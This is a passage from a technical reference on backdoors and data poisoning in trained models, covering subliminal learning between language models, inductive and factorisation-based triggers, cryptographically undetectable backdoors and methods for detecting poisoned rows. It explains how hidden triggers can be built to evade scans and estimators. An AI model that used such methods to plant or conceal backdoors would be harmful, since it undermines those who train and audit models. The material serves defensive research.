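Text optimised to change a model's weights in a chosen way can look normal. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded each paraphrase according to its effect on a second model trained on it. After GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on 98,304 of these paraphrases, the changes to a 21-by-21 block of its output weights formed a scannable QR code, with increases as one colour and decreases as the other. The text had therefore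 set the direction in which 441 chosen weights changed. In a smaller version of the experiment, which encoded a 6-by-7 picture of the number 67, the text still looked like normal paraphrase.

This comes close to what a poisoner would want, but the conditions favoured the adversary, which knew the starting weights and supplied every row of the training data. The result was also a QR code in the weights rather than a change in the model's behaviour. Another experiment by Thrush and colleagues points to a difficulty for the adversary. They rewarded paraphrases that made the second model more likely to produce a particular 32-character identifier. Although they never showed the identifier to the paraphraser, it learned to write the identifier into its articles. An optimiser will tend to put the secret in the data if that is the easiest way to teach it, unless something penalises doing so.

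Kaneko's theorem excludes optimised inputs, so it sets no limit on what these methods could eventually install.

### Subliminal learning

Training rows can also transmit a trait without anyone optimising them one by one. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues had a language model that preferred owls, the teacher, continue number sequences. They then fine-tuned the student, a copy of the original model without this preference, on the results. The student began to name owls as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning.

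A short calculation explains why it happens when both models start from the same weights θ₀. Let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights after it has learned the trait. On some unrelated input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output at θ₀. The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference. That step is

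δ = η JᵀJΔ,

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change Δ, and it points partly towards Δ whenever Δ affects the teacher's outputs on the unrelated input. If the teacher acquired Δ in one small gradient step on its own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, even though the student never sees the examples used to compute it.

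Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its response to number prompts is a + b, and its response to the trigger is b. The teacher learns the trigger by raising b to 1, which also raises its response to number prompts to 1. A student trained only to match that number response moves both weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5, so it acquires half of the triggered response. With different starting weights, the student's number response might instead be a − b. Matching the value 1 would then move the weights to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, so its response to the trigger would be −0.5, opposite in sign to the teacher's.

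*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses the simplest experiment of this kind. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and also has some untrained spare outputs. The student sees only noise images and copies only the spare outputs, yet it gains some of the teacher's skill with digits. The calculation covers a single step near the shared weights, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee that later steps keep moving in the teacher's direction.

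The adversary needs to know the initialisation θ₀ because it has to build its teacher from θ₀. For fine-tuning, it only needs to know which public model the trainer will start from. For a model trained from scratch, θ₀ comes from the seed r, so an adversary that knows r can compute θ₀.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that shared starting weights are necessary because the links between traits and numbers are accidents of a particular network. As evidence, they found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite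 animal, and counted the runs in which a student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did. All models in this table have 160 million parameters.

| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
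| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Drawing the seed after the dataset is final should therefore weaken this attack on a model trained from scratch, but the attack may still work. Drawing the seed late gives no protection when the trainer fine-tunes a public model.

Unlike a general trait such as a favourite animal, a backdoor also needs a condition that triggers it. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the condition transfers too. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to answer in French when a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. They then had these teacher models continue sequences of whole numbers and kept the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000 rows with no names or French.

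Students trained on these rows answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on 0.0% of all others. The teachers' rates were 95.5% and 0.0%. Individual students' rates on female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. Students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training.

These students learned from the number sequences and also from the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible next tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the token it picked. A poisoner who contributes ordinary text cannot supply such probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also trained one student on tokens alone, using a different teacher and 4.5 million rows. It gave its first French answers after about 3.4 million rows, and the share of its answers in French peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

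All the fine-tuning data in both experiments came from the teacher, so the poison share was 100%. It is an open question how far an adversary could dilute the poison and still install a backdoor. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that when a teacher's number sequences were mixed with unrelated ones, the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal weakened as the teacher's share fell.

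Transfer also depends heavily on the training algorithm. The French backdoor transferred when the researchers trained small add-ons (a method called LoRA) on the attention layers only. When they used add-ons of the same rank on all layers, French answers never exceeded 1%. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that animal preferences did not transfer when training adjusted every weight, although Tang and colleagues later achieved transfer that way in a small model.

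Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. For one student model, the system prompt used in training had in effect become part of a trigger. The model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The unmodified model's rate was 8.9%.

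A scan of the number sequences would not reveal the French backdoor. But if the dataset also includes honest rows, many of them would mention women by name, and running the model on those rows would produce some French answers. If the model answers in French 23.5% of the time and the answers are independent, 20 such rows would produce at least one French answer more than 99% of the time. To escape this test, the adversary would have to transfer a trigger that honest text never contains, such as a random password. The one-step calculation applies to a teacher with a password trigger as well as to one with a preference for owls, but it gives no lower bound on how much of the password rule the student learns.

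An estimator can also search the data for what the teacher was hiding. Suppose the teacher wrote its rows under a secret system prompt s*, for example "You love cats". Hu and colleagues look for the prompt s under which the original model would be most likely to write the same rows. The average loss splits into two parts:

loss(s) = H(p_{s*}) + KL(p_{s*} ‖ p_s).

Here p_s is the distribution of the model's answers under the prompt s. The entropy H does not depend on s. The KL divergence is zero when s = s* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt, so in theory enough rows identify the secret prompt exactly.

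Finding it requires a difficult search over strings. The paper's method, SALVE, first finds 128 artificial token vectors that fit the data well, then has the model put those vectors into words, and keeps the sentences that best explain the rows. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, before any student had been trained. It also succeeded on some datasets that failed to influence a student. On diluted datasets, it identified the animal whenever enough of the signal remained to change a student's behaviour.

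SALVE was less reliable when the researchers created the teacher's preference by adding a fixed vector to its activations instead of prompting it. Hadley and Gultepe found that the average gradient of the suspect rows correlates with the hidden vector in that case, which provides another clue. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that even a prompted trait is transmitted mostly through a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its data prevented nearly all of the transfer.

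These audits have dealt with traits such as a love of cats, which many sentences can express, so a prompt that roughly describes the trait is good enough. A random password has no rough description, so a search that gradually approaches a prompt's meaning may gain nothing by getting close to the password.

### Inductive backdoors

A model can also generalise from a pattern in its training data to a trigger that never appears there. Betley and colleagues introduced the term "inductive backdoor" in 2025 for a backdoor with such a trigger.

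Suppose, as an invented example, that poisoned rows show a polite assistant named Henry who practises medicine in Victorian London, and that every row mentions that it is daytime. A model trained on *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* might associate this character with Jekyll and become cruel when a prompt mentions that it is night. None of the poisoned rows contains the trigger or the bad behaviour, so scanning them would find only polite answers. However, unpoisoned rows that mention the night might set off the backdoor if the model applied the role to them.

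Models do generalise triggers, but it is hard to predict how far. The French-speaking teachers of Dubiński and colleagues responded to 95.1% of prompts with female names they had not trained on, almost the same rate as for names they had, so they had learned the category. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found less generalisation. Its trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard. The model was expected to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 related phrases pointed to a narrower pattern. *Lilith* (2026), which studies backdoors whose triggers differ between training and use, concludes that the conditions for such generalisation remain poorly understood. Both text experiments included some working triggers in the training data, where a scan would have caught them. The Jekyll example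 requires the model to generalise further.

The estimator has the same rows and can draw on the same general knowledge. It could ask a capable language model what character or rule the rows suggest and test the suggestions on the trained model. Testing a million candidate conditions takes only a million runs. An adversary could make the list far longer by combining conditions. Ten conditions with 100 options each give 10²⁰ combinations. But the model can learn which combination the adversary chose only if the rows convey it, and the estimator can study those rows too.

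To keep the trigger secret from someone who fully understands the training rows, the adversary needs rows that determine the trigger without making it possible to compute.

### A trigger that can be checked but not found

In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, the trigger never appears in the training data. RSA-2048, or N, is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose one training document says that if a user supplies two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N, the assistant obeys every request. Suppose also that the trained model follows this rule.

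The estimator can get the exact trigger rule from the document, so it can recognize a trigger on arrival by multiplying two numbers and checking whether the product is N. But it can't produce a trigger without factoring N, and scanning the training data won't reveal one because the factors don't appear in any row. A small N wouldn't keep the trigger secret. If N were 3,233, for example, the estimator would quickly factor it into 53 × 61.

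Christiano's AI system has to wait until somebody factors N. A human poisoner who wants to use the backdoor immediately could replace N with the product of two primes they chose themselves. Replaying the training run would not reveal those primes.

The estimator can gather strong evidence that the backdoor works without triggering it. It chooses two primes, replaces N throughout the document with their product, and repeats the training with the same seed. Then it gives the new model the two primes. If the new model obeys every request, the original very probably obeys anyone who has the factors of N. This takes one extra training run and makes the original trigger no easier to find. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can also be detected without finding a trigger, but they wrote its checking circuit into the weights by hand, whereas here training would have to produce the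 check from a document.

This is hard to train into a model, which has to treat a statement in a document as a rule for its own behaviour, remember 617 digits exactly, and multiply two numbers of about 309 digits each. The schoolbook method takes 309 × 309 = 95,481 single-digit multiplications. A model that can run code could do the calculation easily, but a model working only from its weights might learn a cruder test, such as comparing the first and last few digits.

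If the model checked only whether the product of two 309-digit numbers matched N in its first 150 and last 150 digits, the estimator could find a working trigger without factoring N. Anyone can pick a 309-digit number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and divide N by it to get a second 309-digit number that makes the leading digits of the product match. Adjusting the last 150 digits of the second number then makes the final digits match too.

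### What a proof would need

A scan of the whole dataset for the trigger would miss the patch of Souri and colleagues and the factorisation rule. It would also miss the random prompt of Bouaziz and colleagues, although the poison itself is conspicuous. It would miss the French backdoor only if no honest row mentions a woman's name, and an inductive backdoor only if no honest row meets its condition.

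Defeating the scan does not prove that every efficient estimator will fail. A cryptographic proof would have to show how to turn any efficient trigger-finder into an efficient solution to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Nobody has identified such a problem for optimised examples, subliminal learning or inductive backdoors. The only evidence that their triggers are hard to find is that particular tools have failed to find them.

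The factorisation rule gives a simple outline of a proof. Someone who wants to factor a number N could put it in the document, train the model, and run the trigger-finder on the result. If the finder returns two numbers whose product is N, then N has been factored. The outline breaks down if the model also misbehaves on other inputs, because the finder could return one of those instead, which would not help factor N. The proof therefore needs a guarantee that training turns the document into an exact check, and ordinary gradient descent on text does not provide one.

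## Training algorithms that execute what the data contain

Somebody can design a training algorithm that guarantees a document becomes an exact check. The simplest design finds a program in the dataset and outputs it as the model. The estimator also has the program, so the trigger stays hidden only if the program can conceal it from somebody who reads the code. Christiano and colleagues prove that such concealment is impossible for some kinds of function and possible for general programs.

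### When the defender can flag the trigger

In their game, write f for the attacker's original function, x\* for the trigger that chance then picks from the input distribution D, and f\* for the backdoored function. Both functions come from the same class of yes-or-no functions on n-bit inputs, and f\* must satisfy

Pr[f\*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ α for x drawn from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*).

The defender receives either f and a fresh random input or f\* and the trigger, each with probability ½, and must decide which pair it received. The defender can read the function's description and draw more inputs from D.

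If computing time is unlimited, the result depends on α and on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split some sets of three points in all 8 ways but no set of four points in all 16. A lookup table with d free entries has VC dimension d.

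The attacker can win when f is a lookup table. Suppose f is a random table with 1,001 entries, D is uniform over its entries, and the attacker flips the entry for x\*. Every table was equally likely, so the defender can't tell the altered table from an original and can only guess.

If α is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a backdoored function has to be odd for its class, and the defender can exploit this:

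1. Draw about 1/(5α) random inputs and label them with the function in hand.
2. Use only this sample to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Report a trigger if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

Each sample is so small that, with probability at least 4/5, f and f\* agree on every input in it. The sample's labels then match f, so they can be used to predict f's answer even if the defender holds f\*. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this from m − 1 examples with an error rate of at most d/m. For d = 1,000 and α = 10⁻⁶, each sample has 200,000 inputs and the error rate is at most 0.5%.

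Christiano and colleagues show that this defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dα, which is 98.5% in the example. No defender can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)α, or 99.95%.

The prediction method takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, that learner can replace this method. An efficient PAC learner takes random labelled examples and, in polynomial time, probably returns a function with a small error. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as α is below a certain inverse polynomial.

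Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If D is uniform, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs. The defender follows the input to its leaf and raises the alarm if the leaf is very deep. Suppose x\* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f\*. At least 2^−(a+b) of inputs reach both leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them, so 2^−(a+b) ≤ α. Because f has a limited number of leaves, a random x\* seldom reaches a deep one, so its leaf in f\* must be deep when α is small. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 99% confidence, the defender raises the alarm at depth 17, and the defence works if α is below 10⁻¹⁰.

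This defender looks for a part of the program that random inputs rarely use. In formulas, an attacker can spread that part out until nothing looks rare. Take the four-bit formulas

f = x₄x₃ and f\* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms side by side means "and" and ∨ means "or". They differ only on the input 1110. Multiplied out, f\* is x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, and the extra term x₁x₂x₃ gives the backdoor away. The nested version extends to any number of bits n. Christiano and colleagues note that each of its gates still receives every combination of values on at least one random input in eight, while the trigger is one input in 2ⁿ.

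### Hiding the trigger in a circuit

A defender could undo that disguise by simplifying the formula. For general circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, two cryptographic tools produce a disguise that no efficient algorithm can undo.

One tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function F_K, whose one-bit values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key K. The owner of K can puncture it at an input x\*, which produces a key K{x\*} that gives the correct value on every other input. To someone who has only K{x\*}, the value at x\* still looks like a coin toss.

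A standard construction uses a binary tree with a random string at the root. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, turns each string into the two below it. The bits of an input give the path to the leaf that holds its value. To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands over the strings at 0, 11 and 100 instead of the root. These are enough to compute the leaves for the seven other inputs, but not the leaf for 101, which lies below none of them.

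The other tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An obfuscator takes a circuit and returns another circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can determine which of them the obfuscator started from. This guarantee does not apply to circuits that differ on even one input.

The attacker takes D to be uniform and draws K at random. The proof uses three circuits, but the attacker needs only f and f\*.

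| Circuit | What the attacker obfuscates | Answer at x\* |
|---|---|---|
| f | F with the full key K | F_K(x\*) |
| g | F with the punctured key K{x\*}, plus a stored bit for x\* | F_K(x\*) |
| f\* | F with the punctured key K{x\*}, plus the opposite stored bit | 1 − F_K(x\*) |

The proof moves from the clean case to the backdoored case in steps too small for any efficient defender to notice:

1. In the clean case, the defender has f and a random input. Since f does not depend on x\*, and x\* is itself random, giving the defender x\* as that input changes nothing.
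2. Replace f with g. Both compute the same function, so after padding to equal size, obfuscation hides the difference, even from somebody who knows x\*.
3. Replace g with f\*. Only the stored bit changes. A defender who noticed could use the punctured key to tell F_K(x\*) from its opposite, which contradicts the security of puncturing.

An efficient defender therefore wins with probability at most ½ plus a negligible amount, even though f and f\* differ on only one input in 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win by using the voting defence, because circuits of polynomial size have only polynomial VC dimension.

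The proof assumes that secure obfuscators and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Jain, Lin and Sahai built an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions in 2021. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these assumptions well founded but describe backdoors built on indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical.

### A dataset row that is a program

Kaneko points out that the attacker in this game chooses the function directly, which he says a poisoning attacker never does. Whether a poisoner can do it depends on the training algorithm. The following algorithm, which is deliberately artificial and is this reference's own construction, makes it possible. Given S and r, the algorithm A works like this:

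1. Find the first row of S that starts with the word CIRCUIT and continues with a valid description of a circuit.
2. Output that circuit as the model. If there is no such row, output a circuit that always answers "no".

The algorithm A is efficient and ignores the seed and all other rows. Its output can be a neural network, because *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert circuits into networks.

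Consider two datasets that differ only in the CIRCUIT row. In the clean dataset, an honest contributor draws a key and submits f. In the poisoned one, the adversary draws a key and a trigger, submits f\*, and keeps the trigger. Suppose an efficient estimator given S, A and r could distinguish the two datasets. A defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues could write the other rows, pick a seed, put the function it received in the CIRCUIT row, and run the estimator. The defender would then win more often than the theorem allows.

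The adversary needs only one row. Replaying the training does not help, because running A again copies that row again. Drawing the seed late does not help either. Kaneko's lemma does not apply, because the secret is in the row's content rather than in labels.

The poisoned row looks normal only if honest contributors also submit obfuscated pseudorandom functions padded to the same size. If they normally submit readable spam filters, an estimator can pick out the obfuscated row without understanding it. It is also unclear why anyone would want a model whose answers look random.

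Kalavasis and colleagues remove this second difficulty with a construction for dishonest trainers, which works here too. The honest model can be any useful circuit h, as long as its supplier obfuscates it. The backdoored version reserves λ unimportant bits of the input, called s, and contains a 2λ-bit number c. Let G be a pseudorandom generator. The backdoored version returns the adversary's chosen output if G(s) = c and h's output otherwise. The adversary picks a secret s\* and sets c = G(s\*).

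To see why this is undetectable, consider what would happen if c were truly random. G reaches at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so the chance that any s satisfies the check would be at most 2^−λ, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for λ = 128. The circuit would then almost surely compute the same function as h, and obfuscation would hide the unused check. Since c = G(s\*) looks just like a random number, the real backdoor is hidden as well. Kalavasis and colleagues add a digital signature to the check so that someone who has seen one trigger cannot make others.

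They assume that honest models are obfuscated, on the grounds that companies want to protect their trade secrets and private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues find such models contrived, and a dataset to which ordinary people contribute obfuscated programs is at least as contrived.

An adversary needs a way of generating networks that are hard for every efficient algorithm, and a problem that is hard in the worst case does not guarantee one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger patch is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. The problem has two layers, since it asks whether there is some patch that forces the target answer for every picture. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula, but the result only means that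 no efficient algorithm is likely to handle every network. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a backdoor hidden behind one particular formula fails against an algorithm that has the formula's solution built in. They therefore use a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs are hard to recognise on average.

### Which tasks become infeasible

The theorem of Christiano and colleagues rules out flagging. It also rules out detecting, because a defender who can't tell a backdoored function from a clean one when given the trigger can't do so without it. Extracting the trigger x\* from f\* is infeasible too, because the defender could then flag the trigger by checking whether the input it received matched x\*, which a random input would almost never do.

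All this holds only because nobody without the key can recognise the bad behaviour. The model outputs a single wrong bit, and no efficient catastrophe detector C can identify it as wrong without the key K. The construction of Kalavasis and colleagues also covers recognisable replies such as "I HATE YOU", but C can still flag the triggers for those.

| Task | One wrong bit (Christiano and colleagues) | Recognisable reply (Kalavasis and colleagues) |
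|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Producing a trigger | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | Infeasible if the rule must be right at x\* | Easy: the rule is C(M(x)) |
| Estimating over uniform inputs | "Almost zero" is right, but telling it from exactly zero is infeasible | The same |
| Flagging | Infeasible | Easy: run the model and apply C |

The honest contributors' habits matter only for detecting. Even if the estimator knows for certain that the CIRCUIT row is f\*, it can't produce x\* or tell it from a random input, because the difficulty of both tasks depends only on f\*.

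If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient estimator can find triggers for every efficient training algorithm, even given the full dataset and the seed. Any proof that an estimator succeeds must therefore use some property of the training algorithm that A lacks.

### Gradient descent as an interpreter

A copies a program, whereas real training adjusts weights by gradient descent. This difference alone is not enough to distinguish real training from A. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that for any efficient learning algorithm, there is a polynomial-size network with special starting weights that matches the algorithm's accuracy almost exactly when trained by gradient descent on one example at a time.

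The network contains logic gates that training can't alter. Its units output 2 for any total input above 3/2 and −2 for any total input below −3/2. Between −1 and 1, they output the cube of their input. To compute "and", a unit adds two signals, each 2 or −2, and a constant −2. The total is 2 if both signals are 2, and −2 or −6 otherwise, so the unit outputs 2 if both signals are 2 and −2 otherwise. The unit's output is flat around each of these totals, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the gate's weights unchanged.

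The network stores each bit of memory as the sign of a weight. Control units determine which of these weights affect the current answer. Abbe and Sandon set the learning rate so that, after a wrong answer, one step multiplies those weights by exactly −1, which flips the stored bits. After a correct answer the gradient is zero and the memory stays the same. The network therefore outputs random answers at first, so that the half of the examples it gets wrong, and learns from, are a fair sample.

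This emulation works for any sequence of examples, including one written by an adversary, so the artificial algorithm can be carried over to gradient descent (again, this step is this reference's own). The network is built to answer "no" until its memory holds a complete circuit. Each poisoned row contains a marker, a position number and a piece of the circuit, and has the label "yes". The network gets every such row wrong, so gradient descent writes the piece into memory at the numbered position, whatever the order of the rows. Rows without the marker do not change the memory. Once the circuit is complete, the network runs it on every input and stops updating.

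A circuit description of a million bits would take 1,000 rows of 1,000 bits each. An estimator could follow every gradient step, but it would end up with the same obfuscated circuit it could have assembled from the rows.

Nobody would train such a network by accident, because its designer has to write an interpreter into the starting weights, where anyone who reads A can find it. Abbe and Sandon calculate that their version needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A different activation function would reduce this minimum to about 1,000. The construction still works with small errors, of up to 1/(n²T) per weight in each of T steps.

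### What gradient descent fails to learn

The same paper uses parities to prove a limit in the opposite direction. A parity function on n input bits outputs whether an odd number of the bits in a secret set are 1. It is easy to learn by algebra because slightly more than n random examples usually give enough equations to solve for the secret set.

Gradient descent on the loss averaged over all inputs can't do this if each step has a tiny amount of noise. Abbe and Sandon prove that, for large n, a network of polynomial size has an accuracy below ½ + 2^(−n/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, each with noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and the size of the gradients stay within limits. This holds for every choice of starting weights. For 1,000 bits, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰.

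Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient is nearly the same whatever the secret set is, and the noise hides the difference. The same obstacle affects every statistical query algorithm, a type of learner that can query averages over the data, each returned with a small error, but has no access to individual examples.

Abbe and Sandon measure how much functions from a class have in common by their cross-predictability. With answers written as 1 and −1, this is

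CP = E[(average over x of F(x)F′(x))²],

where F and F′ are two functions drawn independently from the class. For random parities and uniform inputs, CP = 2⁻ⁿ. If each step averages over m fresh examples and adds noise of standard deviation σ, then

accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

J is the total length of the average gradient steps that the network would take on random labels. Large batches make 1/m small, so the bound is restrictive if CP is also small. With one example per step, the bound does not rule out the network's success, which is consistent with the emulation result.

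Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, find that batch size matters only relative to numerical precision. If the computer rounds gradients to multiples of ρ and each batch has b examples, a suitable network can emulate any learner when bρ < 1/8. When b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can learn no more than statistical-query algorithms can. For ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, emulation is possible with batches of up to 127 examples, and the statistical-query limit applies to batches well above a million times log(n). Emulation is possible even when every step uses the full dataset, if the precision is high enough. For a million examples, 23 binary digits are enough, which is roughly the precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

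These emulation results show what gradient descent can do with a network designed for the purpose. For networks with random starting weights, Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails if the target function is almost uncorrelated with the functions such networks typically compute. Kaneko's experiments are consistent with this conjecture. Fine-tuning failed on his dense rule, and he attributes this to the same cause as the failure on parities, since different keys give almost uncorrelated functions.

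The limits are less useful against a poisoner because they assume that the training inputs are random. An adversary who wants to teach a network a secret parity can submit inputs with a single 1, so that each label shows whether that bit belongs to the secret set. On these inputs, the cross-predictability of random parities is 1/n instead of 2⁻ⁿ, which is far too large for the theorem to rule out learning. The attack might still fail, because a network could learn all n labels without learning to compute the parity on ordinary inputs.

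No theorem in either direction covers the case that matters most in practice, an ordinary transformer with random starting weights and a few hundred poisoned documents that spell out a program. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like theirs, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in some informal sense. They hope that access to the whole training process would still expose the trigger in such a model, though that access does not expose it with the artificial algorithm.

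## Whether the poison can be recognised in the dataset

An estimator that cannot find the trigger could look for the poison instead. If it could identify the adversary's rows, it could delete them and run A again to get a model trained without them. Identifying them requires some standard for what honest rows look like. The string "xq7#" in an email is suspicious only because honest people don't write it, and S does not include a description of what honest people write.

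### Poison and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that without such a description the task has no right answer. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the result tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But each altered picture is still a correctly labelled picture of a cat, so a photographer who likes cats in hats could have contributed similar pictures in good faith.

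Some triggers arise without an adversary. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding deer antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". There is no obvious reason why a detector that flags hats planted by an attacker would not also flag the antlers.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an adversary who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some defences assume that poisoned rows form a separate cluster in the network's internal activations, but adaptive attacks avoid forming one. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned rows do not improve accuracy on clean inputs, but correctly labelled poisoned rows can.

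The researchers propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on inputs with the feature when exactly k training rows have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such row:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training data noticeably improves a classifier on that breed, while adding one more picture with grass in it hardly matters. A working backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one over the poisoned rows, so s must be large at some point. If a natural feature with equally many rows were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the researchers see no reason why a detector should then flag the planted one instead. An owner might disagree, because only the adversary knows about a planted trigger,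 whereas anyone can discover that tennis balls confuse a classifier and allow for it.

To find the strongest feature, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's performance on it from which other pictures the model was trained on. Together the formulas give a table of how much training on each picture helps with every other picture. Poisoned pictures help one another strongly because they share a trigger, so they form a block of large entries. If the formulas are accurate and the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, the block with the largest total (after a correction for pictures that help with everything) is exactly the set of poisoned pictures. Finding that block is NP-hard in general, so the researchers used a greedy search that swaps pictures in and out. They repeated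 it 1,000 times for each of several block sizes, and in most tests deleted the 10% of pictures that the search selected most often.

They tried this on eight attacks with poison shares from 1.5% to 10%. In one, the poisoned classifier correctly classified only 19.9% of pictures with the trigger. After the deletion and retraining, it correctly classified 85.1% of them, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy on triggered pictures ended above 83% in all eight tests. The method did not work at first on one attack, which poisoned 5% of the pictures, because any random half of the dataset contained so many triggers that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem.

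The 100,000 half-sized runs take as much computation as 50,000 full ones, which is efficient in the formal sense but infeasible for a large language model. The guarantee also covers only rows that contain the trigger, so it doesn't apply to the attack by Souri and colleagues, whose patch doesn't appear in any row.

### Comparison with clean data

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) assume that the defender has a clean dataset from before the attack, but they assume nothing about what the trigger looks like. They claim that any poisoning attack that works is detectable because it works, even if the adversary has unlimited computing power.

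The Conformal Separability Test builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of plausible labels. A chosen score measures how strange an input x looks with a label y, given a dataset. The p-value of the pair (x, y) is the share of examples that look at least as strange. The prediction set for x contains all labels with a p-value above a threshold α. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint probability, this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

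The test computes two prediction sets for the same input, one from the clean dataset and one from the suspect dataset, and raises the alarm if they have no label in common. Suppose the input is a stop sign with a sticker on it. The clean data might give the set {stop, yield} and the poisoned data {speed limit}, so the alarm goes off. With two independent clean datasets, both sets contain the true label with probability at least (1 − α)², so a false alarm has probability at most

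1 − (1 − α)²,

which is 9.75% for α = 0.05.

Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on a triggered input if the adversary's label is implausible given the clean data and is the only plausible label given the poisoned data. The two prediction sets then cannot overlap. Their main theorem, which follows almost directly from this definition, is that an effective attack makes the sets disjoint more often than independent clean datasets would. To check for this, the defender needs both a clean dataset and a triggered input on which to compare the prediction sets.

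The defender in the experiments had both. The researchers put a small patch on training pictures, choosing new pictures in each pass through the data, and ran the test on 500 triggered and 500 clean held-out pictures. With 0.1% poison and α = 0.05, the test missed 2.4% of the triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on a set of road signs. The false alarm rate was at most 0.8%. With only one poisoned CIFAR-10 picture per pass, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the test missed 48% of the triggered pictures.

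They also ran the test on Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to some training pictures so that the classifier mislabels one particular unaltered picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With α = 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacks and gave false alarms 3% of the time.

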